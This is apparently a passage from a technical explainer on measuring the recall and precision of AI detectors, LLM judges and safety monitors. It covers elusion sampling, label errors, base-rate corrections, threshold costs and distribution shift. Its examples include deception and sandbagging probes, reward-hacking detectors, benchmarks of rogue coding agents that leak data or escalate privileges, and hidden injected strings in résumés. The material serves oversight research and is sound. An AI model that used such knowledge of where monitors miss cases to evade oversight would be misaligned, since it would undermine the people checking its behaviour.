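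Standard sample sizes can give false confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives the history of what it calls an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, large enough to estimate elusion with a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin applies when half the documents are relevant. At an elusion rate of 1% it shrinks to 0.4 points, but that is still 40% of the elusion rate, and the estimate of recall can be off by about nine points in either direction. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for describing samples by their margin of error, because this implies that the same margin applies to recall.

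### A sample without a single miss

If the developer had read only 100 unflagged responses, there would have been a 37% chance that none of them was a miss (0.99¹⁰⁰). In that case, the formula would have given a recall of 100%.

If a sample of n unflagged responses contains no misses, the upper 95% limit on the elusion rate is about 3 ÷ n. This is called the rule of three. It holds because the probability of finding no misses is (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the elusion rate, and this falls to 5% when e is about 3 ÷ n. For 100 responses the limit is 3%, or 29,400 misses among the 980,000 unflagged responses, so recall could be as low as 16,000 ÷ 45,400 = 35%. To rule out a recall below 90% at the same confidence level, the developer would need to read about 1,650 unflagged responses without finding a miss.

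Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own systems a perverse incentive to take small samples. A small sample also overestimates recall on average, even when it contains misses. In one of his scenarios, a search retrieves 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 25%. The other 3,000 are among 100,000 documents it did not retrieve, and the evaluator reads 100 of these. On average, three will be relevant, and each stands for 1,000 documents. If the evaluator happens to find two, estimated recall rises to about 33%, but finding four lowers it only to 20%. Because the overestimates are larger than the underestimates, the average estimate is 31%.

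The confidence interval for recall should also be asymmetric. Webber recommends working out a probability distribution for the number of relevant documents in each group, drawing many pairs of values from the two distributions, and calculating recall for each pair. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In his tests, this method was more accurate than the usual one of adding and subtracting a margin of error.

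The rule of three also gives an upper bound on recall when a detector catches nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Lei studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human review of 100 test conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations, but the automatic quality gate flagged none of the conversations. Its recall on such defects is therefore probably below 3 ÷ 23 = 13%.

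But the LLM judge behind the gate had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, yet the gate passed them all because it responded only to crashes and failed hard-coded checks. Counting the notes as flags would have given a very different recall, so a recall figure has to be reported with a definition of which output counts as a flag.

### Errors in the labels

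Rarity also makes recall estimates sensitive to small labelling errors. Suppose the detector in the worked example missed nothing, but the labellers wrongly mark one acceptable response in 100 as undesirable. They would find about 20 apparent misses in the sample of 2,000, which scales up to 9,800 among all unflagged responses. The detector's estimated recall would then be 62%, even though its true recall is 100%.

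Labellers also overlook real cases, which has the opposite effect. When two people independently labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Both found defects in only 8, so the second person missed almost half of what the first had found. Reviewers sometimes report defects that aren't there. In another batch, they raised 147 suspected issues, and a second round of checking confirmed 85 and refuted 22. Because of these false reports, labelling errors could also make the gap between the judge and human reviewers look larger than it is, whereas Zhang and colleagues conclude that they can only make it look smaller.

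False positives among the labels take little work to remove, because only a few cases need a second reading. If a second labeller rereads the 20 apparent misses in the worked example and confirms only 10, the estimated number of misses falls to 4,900 and estimated recall rises to 77%. Overlooked cases take more work to find, because somebody has to reread some of the other 1,980 responses.

Labellers should also work without seeing the detector's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the LLM judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it. Labellers who know that a detector has passed a response are therefore more likely to overlook a miss, which inflates the recall estimate.

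Even careful human reviewers are sometimes less accurate than the detector. OpenAI had people check the verdicts of an automatic grader that looked for factual errors in GPT-5's answers, and the reviewers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the reviewers did. Counting every disagreement as the grader's mistake would have understated its accuracy.

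### Sampling by detector score

Developers can estimate recall more precisely with the same number of labels by using the detector's scores. Responses that scored just below the threshold are more likely to be misses than those with very low scores, so developers divide the unflagged responses into score bands, sample each band separately, and add up the estimated number of misses.

Suppose 30,000 of the 980,000 unflagged responses scored just below the threshold, and 20% of those 30,000 are undesirable, compared with 0.4% of the other 950,000. These figures are again assumed, and they give the same total of 6,000 + 3,800 = 9,800 misses. With 2,000 labels, the estimate is most precise when about 330 go to the upper band and 1,670 to the lower one. It is then as precise as an estimate from a simple random sample of about 3,700 responses.

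This method requires only random sampling within each band. If the scores are uninformative, the estimate is still sound, but the developer needs just as many labels as without them. Reading only the upper band and assuming that the lower one is clean would overstate recall. In the example, it would overlook 3,800 misses and put recall at 73% instead of 62%. It would also leave out the misses with the lowest scores, which are probably the ones the developer most needs to see.

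### Correcting a flag rate

Once a developer knows the detector's error rates, there are two ways to work out the base rate from the flag rate. The simpler one follows from counting the caught cases in two ways. They are the base rate times recall, and they are also the flag rate times precision, so

base rate = flag rate × precision ÷ recall

In the worked example this gives 2% × 80% ÷ 62% = 2.6%, or about 25,800 undesirable responses per million.

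Wang and colleagues used this formula to estimate how often users get a model to break its safety rules. Their detector was a score calculated from a safety classifier's activations. When they measured precision and recall on one style of attack and applied the ratio of the two to another style, the estimate was off by about 42%. Measuring the ratio again on the new attacks reduced the error to 2.93%, so the detector still worked on them once the correction was updated.

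The other method, the Rogan–Gladen formula, uses the false alarm rate instead of precision. Epidemiologists introduced it in 1978 for screening tests, and it is the formula applied earlier to Anthropic's flag rate of 9%:

base rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator relies on recall and the false alarm rate, which, unlike precision, can stay the same when the base rate changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the share of positive cases in the labelled set. The Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed within about 0.7 percentage points of the true value on average, while the paper's own method was off by 14 points at the extremes.

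However, the formula magnifies errors when its denominator, recall minus the false alarm rate, is small. In the same paper, the denominator was about 0.44, so an error in the flag rate more than doubled in the corrected estimate. The formula can also give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the false alarm rate on one of its datasets from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative. When a detector flags nothing, as happened with the ordering agent's gate, the formula gives zero or less regardless of how many defects there are.

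The choice of correction can matter even more when a classifier sorts cases into many categories. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a list of the ten most important risks in applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the expert ranking with public incident records. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 risk categories or marked them as out of scope. The researchers measured precision by combining 323 hand-checked classifications with a reviewer's labels for 1,200 incidents. Precision was 93% for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), 31% for exposure of hidden context, and 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which store text as lists of numbers.

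Lambros and Wilson corrected each category's count for both precision and recall, using a Bayesian model that treats the two rates as uncertain. Suppose the classifying models put 100 incidents in the vector database category. At 13% precision, only 13 belong there. If we assume 50% recall, meaning the models found half the incidents that belong there, the true number is 26. Low precision by itself lowers the corrected count and only missed incidents raise it, yet the report describes large upward corrections for categories with low precision.

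Some of the corrections depend almost entirely on assumptions. For incidents from a database of news reports, the researchers had no measurements of precision, and none of recall for 16 of the 20 categories. Their model started from an average precision of 50% and a recall of about 1%. With those values, ten labelled incidents would become an estimated 500 (10 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01). The resulting intervals are wide, and many categories could occupy any of ten or more places in the ranking.

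A correction factor also could not estimate the number of incidents in a category that the classifier never used, because any multiple of zero is zero. The version used to produce the ranking never marked an incident as out of scope, although about 38% of the human-labelled incidents were, so its recall for that category was zero.

The human labels were uncertain too, because one reviewer produced all 1,200. The reviewer first labelled each incident without seeing the models' votes and disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer overruled the consensus on 553 incidents, or 46%. The drop suggests that the reviewer changed many labels because of the votes.

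### Calibrating an LLM judge

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to LLM judges. People label a small calibration set to measure how often the judge is wrong. The judge then labels a much larger set, and the formula corrects the result for those errors. A developer could use this method to estimate the elusion rate without having people read thousands of unflagged responses.

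The saving largely disappears when misses are rare. Suppose a judge with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2% reads a large sample of the unflagged responses in the worked example. It will flag 2.88% of them, and about two-thirds of those flags will be false alarms. If the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly, the formula recovers the elusion rate of 1%. But if the developer puts the false alarm rate at 1.5%, the estimated recall of the original detector falls to 51%, and at 2.5% the estimate rises to 79%. Measuring the false alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 human labels on acceptable responses, which is more than the 2,000 labels in the original sample.

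The developer can estimate the elusion rate more efficiently by having people label a sample of the judge's flags and using the formula with precision. If they label 500 flags and find that 31% are correct, the estimated elusion rate is 2.88% × 31% ÷ 90% = 1%. Sampling error in those 500 labels leaves a range of about 59% to 65% for the detector's recall. But the range is this narrow only because it treats the judge's recall as exactly 90%, when the judge's true recall is also unknown. If the judge finds just 45% of the misses, there are twice as many misses as estimated, and the detector's recall is also 45%.

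Testing the judge on a general test set may overestimate its recall on unflagged cases. The undesirable responses among these cases are the ones the detector missed, and many of them are likely to be difficult for the judge too. Somebody therefore has to find such responses and include them in the calibration set.

Researchers often have to assume that the judge's error rates on a labelled sample also apply to the rest of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers made similar points. People labelled 164 pairs, and the researchers used the resulting error rates to correct the judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs in which both comments came from human reviewers, but the labelled sample had none. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates apply to those pairs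 plausible but untested.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers a method that doesn't need the judge's error rates to carry over:

estimate = share labelled undesirable by people + λ × (judge's flag rate on the large set − judge's flag rate on the human-labelled set)

The human labels provide the estimate, and the judge's verdicts adjust for any difference between the small sample and the large one. The weight λ controls how much those verdicts count and can be close to zero if the judge is poor. The method assumes that the human-labelled responses are a random sample from the same model's traffic, so a developer has to collect new labels for each model. A Rogan–Gladen calibration can be used for several models only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them.

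### Test sets of cases somebody noticed

Many developers instead measure recall on a collection of known bad cases. But each case had to be noticed before it could be added, and if the detector being tested found most of them, its recall on the collection will be too high. Suppose a developer gathers 900 cases that the detector correctly flagged and 100 that it missed but users complained about. The detector's recall on this collection will be 90%, even if its recall on all traffic is 62%. Users don't complain about sycophantic answers that please them, so any of these that the detector misses will be absent from the collection.

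Test sets can also lead to underestimates of recall. OpenAI built the harmful-content benchmarks for GPT-5.4 Thinking around cases in which its existing models had not responded well, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Deliberately difficult cases help developers find weaknesses, but a detector's recall may be lower on them than on ordinary cases. How the cases were selected also matters for Anthropic's 52-case test set for its coding agent, Claude Code.

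In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked models about invented films, cities and scientists, and used an automatic scorer to flag answers that made unsupported claims about them. When the follow-up prompt only asked the model to reconsider, the scorer's precision was 67% on a set weighted towards difficult answers and 96% on a balanced sample. The reference labels came from another language model, so both figures measure agreement between two automatic systems. The difference still shows how much a result can depend on which cases the researcher checks.

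### OpenAI's deception monitor

The *GPT-5 System Card* gives all the figures needed for the simpler correction. OpenAI ran a monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor looked for deception in the models' written reasoning. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, it had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. If both figures held on real traffic, 100,000 responses from each model would break down as follows:

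| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,800 | 2,100 |
| Correctly flagged (81%) | 3,888 | 1,701 |
| Deceptive in total (correct flags ÷ 84%) | 4,629 | 2,025 |
| Missed | 741 | 324 |

The two corrections nearly cancel here, so the estimated base rates of 4.6% and 2.0% are close to the flag rates. But precision is unlikely to be 81% for both models. If it is 81% for o3, the monitor raises 912 false alarms per 100,000 responses, a false alarm rate of just under 1%. If that rate and the recall are the same for gpt-5-thinking, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives about 1,380 deceptive responses per 100,000 instead of 2,025. Precision would then be only about 55%, because the number of false alarms stays nearly constant while the number of deceptive responses falls. The estimated drop in deceptive responses from o3 to gpt-5-thinking would be 70% instead of 56%.

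The precision could also be wrong for both models, since it depends on the share of deceptive conversations in the internal dataset, which the card does not give. If half were deceptive, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would imply a false alarm rate of about 20%. The rate on real traffic must be far lower, because the monitor flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses. Either far fewer than half of the dataset's conversations were deceptive (at most about 10%, if the false alarm rate was the same as on traffic), or its acceptable conversations were much harder to classify than ordinary ones.

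*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports how far precision fell outside a balanced test for a satellite service's classifier, which looks for underwater waves in radar images of the ocean. On a test set where half the images contained waves, its precision was 79.4%. In operation, where about one image in 20 contains waves, it was 19.2%. The change in base rate alone would reduce precision to about 17%, so the classifier's error rates need not have worsened. Precision across all incoming images is probably below 19.2%, because experts mostly review images that are likely to contain waves.

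The deception figures also combine serious and minor cases. When OpenAI sorted the flagged responses by type, gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 in every category except leaving out citations that the system prompt required, and in many of those cases there were no relevant sources to cite. If the monitor's recall differs between categories, its overall recall will change when the mix of categories changes, which can happen after release as users find new ways to use a model.

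### When a measured fall is real

OpenAI reported that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. These are relative changes, so they can be accurate even if the detector misses many cases. If the detector has no false positives and catches the same share of sycophantic responses from both models, its recall cancels out when one model's flag rate is divided by the other's. Recall could differ between free and paying users without affecting either figure, as long as it was the same for both models within each group.

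If these conditions don't hold, the true change can be larger or smaller than the measured one. For the table, we assume that 10% of GPT-4o's responses were sycophantic and that the flag rate then fell by 69%. We also assume the error rates.

| Detector's errors | True rate for gpt-5-main | True fall |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 60% for both models, no false alarms | 3.1% | 69% |
| Recall 60% and false alarm rate 2% for both models | 0.7% | 93% |
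| Recall 60% for GPT-4o and 30% for gpt-5-main, no false alarms | 6.2% | 38% |

False alarms at a constant rate make the reduction in sycophancy look smaller than it is, because they remain when the sycophancy disappears. If recall falls, the reduction looks larger than it is, because the detector misses more of the remaining sycophancy.

Good overall accuracy doesn't rule out such errors. Crayton derives the error in a measured difference between two conditions. In each condition, the flag rate differs from the true rate by

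b = false alarm rate × (1 − base rate) − miss rate × base rate

and the measured difference is wrong by the value of b in one condition minus its value in the other. Across all conditions, his scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). But its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, depending on how the prompt was worded. With only 48 responses per condition, this variation could be due to chance, so he also compared 300 matched pairs of responses. According to the scorer, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. According to the reference labels, the increase was only 2.3 points, and it could have been zero.

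Training GPT-5 against a sycophancy score favoured any answer that scored well, including any sycophantic answers the scorer missed. If OpenAI measured prevalence with a similar scorer, that scorer's recall may have been lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, as in the last row of the table. Human labels on random samples of unflagged responses from both models would show whether this happened.

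## Thresholds, base rates and the price of higher recall

A developer can raise a detector's recall by lowering its threshold. Many choose not to, because the extra false alarms block good answers or take up reviewers' time. Acceptable cases usually far outnumber undesirable ones, so even a small rise in the false alarm rate can add far more false alarms than correct detections.

### Precision at different base rates

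The caught cases, as a share of all cases, are recall times the base rate. The false alarms are the false alarm rate times the share of acceptable cases, which is one minus the base rate. It follows that

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The table applies this to a hypothetical detector with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, for 100,000 responses.

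| Base rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 7,200 | 1,800 | 4,550 | 61% |
| 1% | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The detector has the same recall and false alarm rate in all three rows, but at a base rate of 0.1% it raises 62 false alarms for every undesirable response it catches. Even if it caught all 100 undesirable responses at that base rate, precision would only rise to 2%. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.08%.

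Pulipaka and colleagues checked a sycophancy judge against human labels. Its precision was 83% on a sample where 62% of the answers were sycophantic. Anthropic's grader flagged 9% of guidance conversations for sycophancy. At that base rate, the judge's recall of 81% and false alarm rate of 26% would give a precision of about 23%. In 1,000 answers, the judge would catch 73 of the 90 sycophantic ones and raise about 240 false alarms. Given the uncertainty in the false alarm rate alone, the precision could be anywhere from 14% to 40%.

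Differences in base rate can also make one judge seem more prone to over-flagging than another. Pulipaka and colleagues used a second judge to look for answers that brought stored personal facts into unrelated conversations. Its precision was only 68%, which they interpret as a slight tendency to over-flag. However, their percentages imply that it wrongly flagged 8 of 32 acceptable answers, or 25%, about the same rate as the sycophancy judge. The main difference was that only 38% of the answers it checked were bad. If 62% had been bad, its precision would have been about 85%.

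### Choosing a threshold from the costs

How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a case has probability p of being undesirable. Letting it through costs p × M on average, where M is the cost of a miss. Stopping it costs (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Stopping it is therefore cheaper when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the developer of a chat product thinks a sycophantic answer does three times as much harm as withholding a good one, the guardrail should stop any answer with more than a 1 in 4 chance of being sycophantic. If a coding agent is about to delete files with no backup, and a mistaken deletion does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary request for confirmation, the agent should ask the user whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1 in 1,000.

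The next table compares two thresholds for each product, per 10,000 cases. One has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and the other has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 8%. The base rates are 5% for the chat product and 0.1% for the agent. All these figures, including the costs, are assumptions, and costs are measured in units of one false alarm.

| | Missed | False alarms | Total cost |
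|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat, high threshold** | 200 | 190 | 790 |
| **Chat, low threshold** | 100 | 760 | 1,060 |
| **Agent, high threshold** | 4 | 200 | 4,200 |
| **Agent, low threshold** | 2 | 799 | 2,799 |

The chat developer does better with the high threshold, even though it misses 40% of the sycophantic answers. For the agent, the low threshold is better, although it adds about 600 false alarms to prevent two deletions. Developers rarely know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but they may only need to know whether the ratio is above or below the break-even point. In this example, the low threshold is better if a miss is more than 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm in the chat product, or more than 300 times as bad for the agent.

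The rule for p works only if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities for the traffic it will see. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on a test set where half the cases are undesirable, and the detector gives a case a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of cases in deployment are undesirable, the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A developer without calibrated scores can still measure recall and the false alarm rate at several thresholds and compare total costs, as in the table.

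*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) also recommends choosing thresholds by how serious false alarms are compared with missed cases. Its detector looks for reward hacking, in which a system trained by trial and error earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Raising the detector's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 increased precision from 78.4% to about 85–90% and reduced recall from 81.7% to 65–70%. For language models, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, 2026) reports 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 human-labelled examples.

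Whether the higher threshold is worthwhile depends heavily on the base rate. Experts found reward hacking in 21.3% of the 2,156 training episodes that Shihab and colleagues used to measure accuracy. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, the higher threshold avoids about 27 false alarms per 1,000 episodes but misses about 30 more hacking episodes, so it is better only if a false alarm is worse than a miss. If just 1% of episodes involved hacking, the same change would avoid about 34 false alarms and miss only 1.4 more hacking episodes, so it would be better unless a miss were more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm.

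### Why a high ROC area can hide poor recall

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen undesirable case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, although few developers could run a guardrail at a rate above 5%. A detector that caught nothing at false alarm rates up to 5% and everything above that would have an area of 0.95, but it would be useless as a guardrail.

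*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in monitors for AI agents. The monitors combined the model's activations with information an outside observer could see. They had to reach at least 80% recall at false alarm limits of both 5% and 10%, and they failed on both datasets.

| Test data | ROC area | Recall at 5% limit | Recall at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
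| MUP | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| LASR, new requests only | 0.943 | 71% | 77% |

Some of the shortfall comes from the safety margin the researchers added when setting thresholds, to keep the false alarm rate within the limit. On the new LASR requests, the false alarm rate at the 5% limit was 2.1%. Without the margin, a monitor using activations alone reached 81% recall on LASR at the 10% limit, but its false alarm rate was 11.4%. At the 5% limit, adding activations to the observable information raised recall by 26 percentage points on MUP and by 8 points on the new LASR requests.

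The gap is wider for probes on unfamiliar data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tested five deception probes on examples unlike their training data. Their ROC areas ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, but at a false alarm rate of 1% they caught only 1.8% to 7.5% of the deception. Flagging cases at random would catch 1%. The probe with the lowest area caught 2.3%, slightly more than the 1.8% caught by a probe with an area of 0.68. The paper omits this measure for test sets with fewer than 100 acceptable cases, because a single false alarm would put the rate above 1%.

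ROC area is a sensible measure when a detector isn't about to be deployed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it to compare how well different internal representations separate lies from truthful statements, a comparison that doesn't depend on any one threshold. The paper acknowledges that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false alarms, and leaves recall at such limits to future work.

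### StepShield: recall and timing

A guardrail on an agent has to flag violations in time as well as correctly. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure whether flags on coding agents come in time. They started from 127 incident patterns, drawn from security databases, public incident reports and agents that team members had monitored at work. The patterns cover six kinds of violation, such as leaking data, destroying it, or gaining permissions the agent was not given.

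Language models then wrote step-by-step records of agents at work, which Felicia and colleagues call trajectories. Each rogue trajectory has a clean counterpart with the same task, and a label marks the step where the rogue agent first departs from what it was authorised to do. The full benchmark has 9,429 trajectories, but the main results come from 108 rogue and 108 clean ones, based on incident patterns that the researchers had not used to develop the detectors. Each detector saw one action at a time, before the agent carried it out, and only its first flag counted.

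The measure of timing is the early intervention rate:

early intervention rate = rogue trajectories flagged within 3 steps of the first rogue step ÷ all rogue trajectories flagged

A flag before the first rogue step earns no credit, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. The four detectors tested were an LLM judge (GPT-4.1-mini), a guard that matches actions against 847 text patterns, a set of behavioural rules in 23 categories, and a hybrid of the pattern guard and the judge. The last column shows the precision that the precision formula gives at a base rate of 8.1%.

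| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | Early intervention rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLM judge** | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 60% |
| **Pattern guard** | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 9% |
| **Behavioural rules** | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | 8% |
| **Hybrid** | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 13% |

The pattern guard has a recall of 86% but a false alarm rate of 78%, so a flag raises the probability that the agent is rogue only from 8.1% to 8.9%. On average, its first flag came five steps before the violation, and its early intervention rate was about the same as for flags at random steps (0.24). Most of its apparent detections were false alarms that happened to occur in rogue trajectories. Recall multiplied by the early intervention rate is the share of all rogue trajectories flagged in time, which is 85% for the judge and 20% for the pattern guard.

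The hybrid had the same weakness because its pattern guard checked every step first and passed only uncertain ones to the judge, so the judge never saw the guard's confident false alarms and could not correct them. A second check can ease the trade-off between recall and false alarms only if it reviews the first detector's flags.

The LLM judge's early intervention rate was 1.00 for destructive actions but only 0.72 for privilege escalation, where an agent gives itself extra permissions. These figures are rough because each category had about 18 rogue trajectories.

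Switching the judge's model from GPT-4.1-mini to OpenAI's o4-mini lowered recall to 88%, but it also lowered the false alarm rate to 0.9%, which raises precision at the 8.1% base rate from 60% to 89%. GPT-4.1-mini is the better choice at that base rate if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, a miss would have to be more than about 620 times as bad. The two models' results differ by eight rogue trajectories and five clean ones, so these break-even points are approximate.

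Felicia and colleagues chose the 8.1% base rate when they assembled the benchmark's large test set. If only 0.1% of real agent runs were rogue, the GPT-4.1-mini judge's precision would be 1.7%.

The judge's error rates may also differ on other data. On a larger set of 1,278 paired trajectories, the same judge had a recall of 62% and a false alarm rate of 36.4%, which gives a precision of 13% at the 8.1% base rate. The pattern guard's false alarm rate on that set was 18.6%, about half the judge's. Felicia and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the set's clean trajectories, which came from the same templates as the detection patterns and were therefore easy for the pattern guard and hard for the judge. That may explain the false alarms, but not why the judge missed 38% of the rogue trajectories instead of 5%.

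Improving a detector can sometimes raise recall and reduce false alarms together, whereas moving its threshold trades one error for the other. When asked only whether a step was safe, the detector had a recall of 52% and a false alarm rate of 44.2% on the larger set. Adding a list of violation types and examples to the prompt raised recall to 62% and lowered the false alarm rate to 36.4%.

### Forcing recall to 99%

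When a miss would be very harmful, a developer may decide to catch nearly everything and accept the resulting false alarms. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) measured this trade-off. Its detector looks for short strings, hidden in documents, that make certain language models lose track of what they have already read. It classifies each token using the activations of a small language model. The researchers inserted 15 such strings into copies of 2,483 résumés, so that about 0.5% of all tokens were malicious.

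The tests covered strings the detector had seen in training, single strings left out of training, and whole families of five similar strings left out together. Each test compared the threshold that best balanced precision and recall with one low enough to catch 99% of malicious tokens.

| Test | Recall at best balance | Precision at best balance | Precision at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar strings | 97% | 97% | 87% |
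| One string left out (average) | 96% | 97% | 81% |
| First family left out | 70% | 89% | 0.8% |
| Second family left out | 77% | 85% | 9.7% |
| Third family left out | 74% | 82% | 1.0% |

On familiar strings, gaining the last two points of recall adds many false alarms but is still practical. For every 10,000 malicious tokens, the lower threshold catches about 215 more and adds about 1,140 false alarms, or roughly five for each extra catch. For two of the three unfamiliar families, 99% recall is impractical because the detector would have to flag more than half of all tokens. The detector scores many malicious tokens in these families no higher than ordinary text, so no threshold can separate the two.

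Even the recall of 70–77% at the best balance is optimistic for unfamiliar strings, because Le Mercier and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data. These thresholds (0.04 to 0.21) were much lower than the best threshold for familiar strings (0.34), so a developer who had seen only familiar strings would set the threshold too high and miss more.

The detector does better at classifying whole documents, since one confidently flagged token is enough to identify a tampered résumé. On familiar strings, it caught 99.2% of tampered résumés with a precision of 99.6%. But a third of the résumés in that test were tampered with. If only one in 1,000 were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 33%, so two of every three flagged applicants would be innocent. The detector's most common false alarms on individual tokens involved semicolons, the pronoun "I" and words such as "System".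 Le Mercier and colleagues warn that these may be more common in some writing styles or among some groups of people, and recommend that a person review every flagged résumé before anyone rejects it.

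## Why recall falls after deployment

A recall figure describes one detector on one dataset, labelled under one policy, with outputs from one version of the monitored model. If any of these changes (distribution shift), the figure may no longer hold. Deployed detectors encounter unfamiliar cases all the time, and Le Mercier and colleagues' detector for hidden strings did much worse on strings from a family that was new to it.

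Overall recall is an average of the detector's recall on each kind of undesirable case, weighted by how common that kind is:

recall = Σₖ wₖ × Rₖ

Overall recall is the sum of wₖRₖ over all kinds of undesirable case, where wₖ is the share of cases that are of kind k and Rₖ is the recall on that kind. Suppose a sycophancy detector catches 90% of open flattery and 15% of implied deference. If 60% of the sycophancy is open flattery, overall recall is 60%. If a new model flatters less openly and open flattery's share drops to 20%, overall recall falls to 30%, although the detector is no worse at catching either kind. Overall recall can also fall because Rₖ drops, for example when the same behaviour appears in another language.

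### Behaviours and rules missing from training

A classifier learns what to flag from labelled examples. If a developer later adds a rule, the old examples don't teach the classifier to flag violations of it. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, measured this effect with a rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. For Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver, two classifiers trained only to recognise harmful content, recall was about 12 percentage points lower on this rule than on the rules they had learned. A third classifier, WildGuard, whose training data covered the rule, caught 91% of the violations on the same dataset.

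Deception detectors have a similar problem because deception takes many forms. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on deceptive role-play and tested it on other behaviours. The probe's area under the ROC curve was 0.71 on one insider-trading test and 0.61 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Restricting the probe to selected components of the activations raised these figures to 0.88 and 0.66.

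*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and argues against a universal deception detector. On one dataset, matching the probe to the type of deception raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.37, which is worse than guessing, to 0.70. But a narrow probe has lower recall on deception outside its scope, so a developer who relies on one also needs to know how much of the deception in real traffic falls within that scope.

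Some detectors work well on topics missing from their training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that removing four randomly chosen risk topics from the training data caused a notable drop in accuracy only for copyright violations, to 62.2%. Copyright violations may be harder to infer from other topics because a request to copy a text looks harmless unless the reader knows who owns it.

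### Guard models on unseen data

Much of the evidence on unfamiliar data comes from guard models, which screen requests and replies for harmful content. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of published test prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The 95% interval for the second figure is about 27% to 42%, so sampling error can't explain the difference. The new prompts were less explicit and therefore harder. Some of the published prompts may also have been in the model's training data, in which case 91.0% overstated its accuracy even before deployment.

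Probes can lose even more accuracy when the data change. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for detecting malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on test data resembling their training data, but 15 to 99 percentage points less accurate on other datasets. It concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of what makes a request harmful.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 existing detectors in 13 language settings, using rules taken from 17 regulatory documents. The table shows five of them. The first column gives the average F1 score on older multilingual benchmarks, and the other columns cover difficult requests with local context and replies close to the boundary of what the rules allow.

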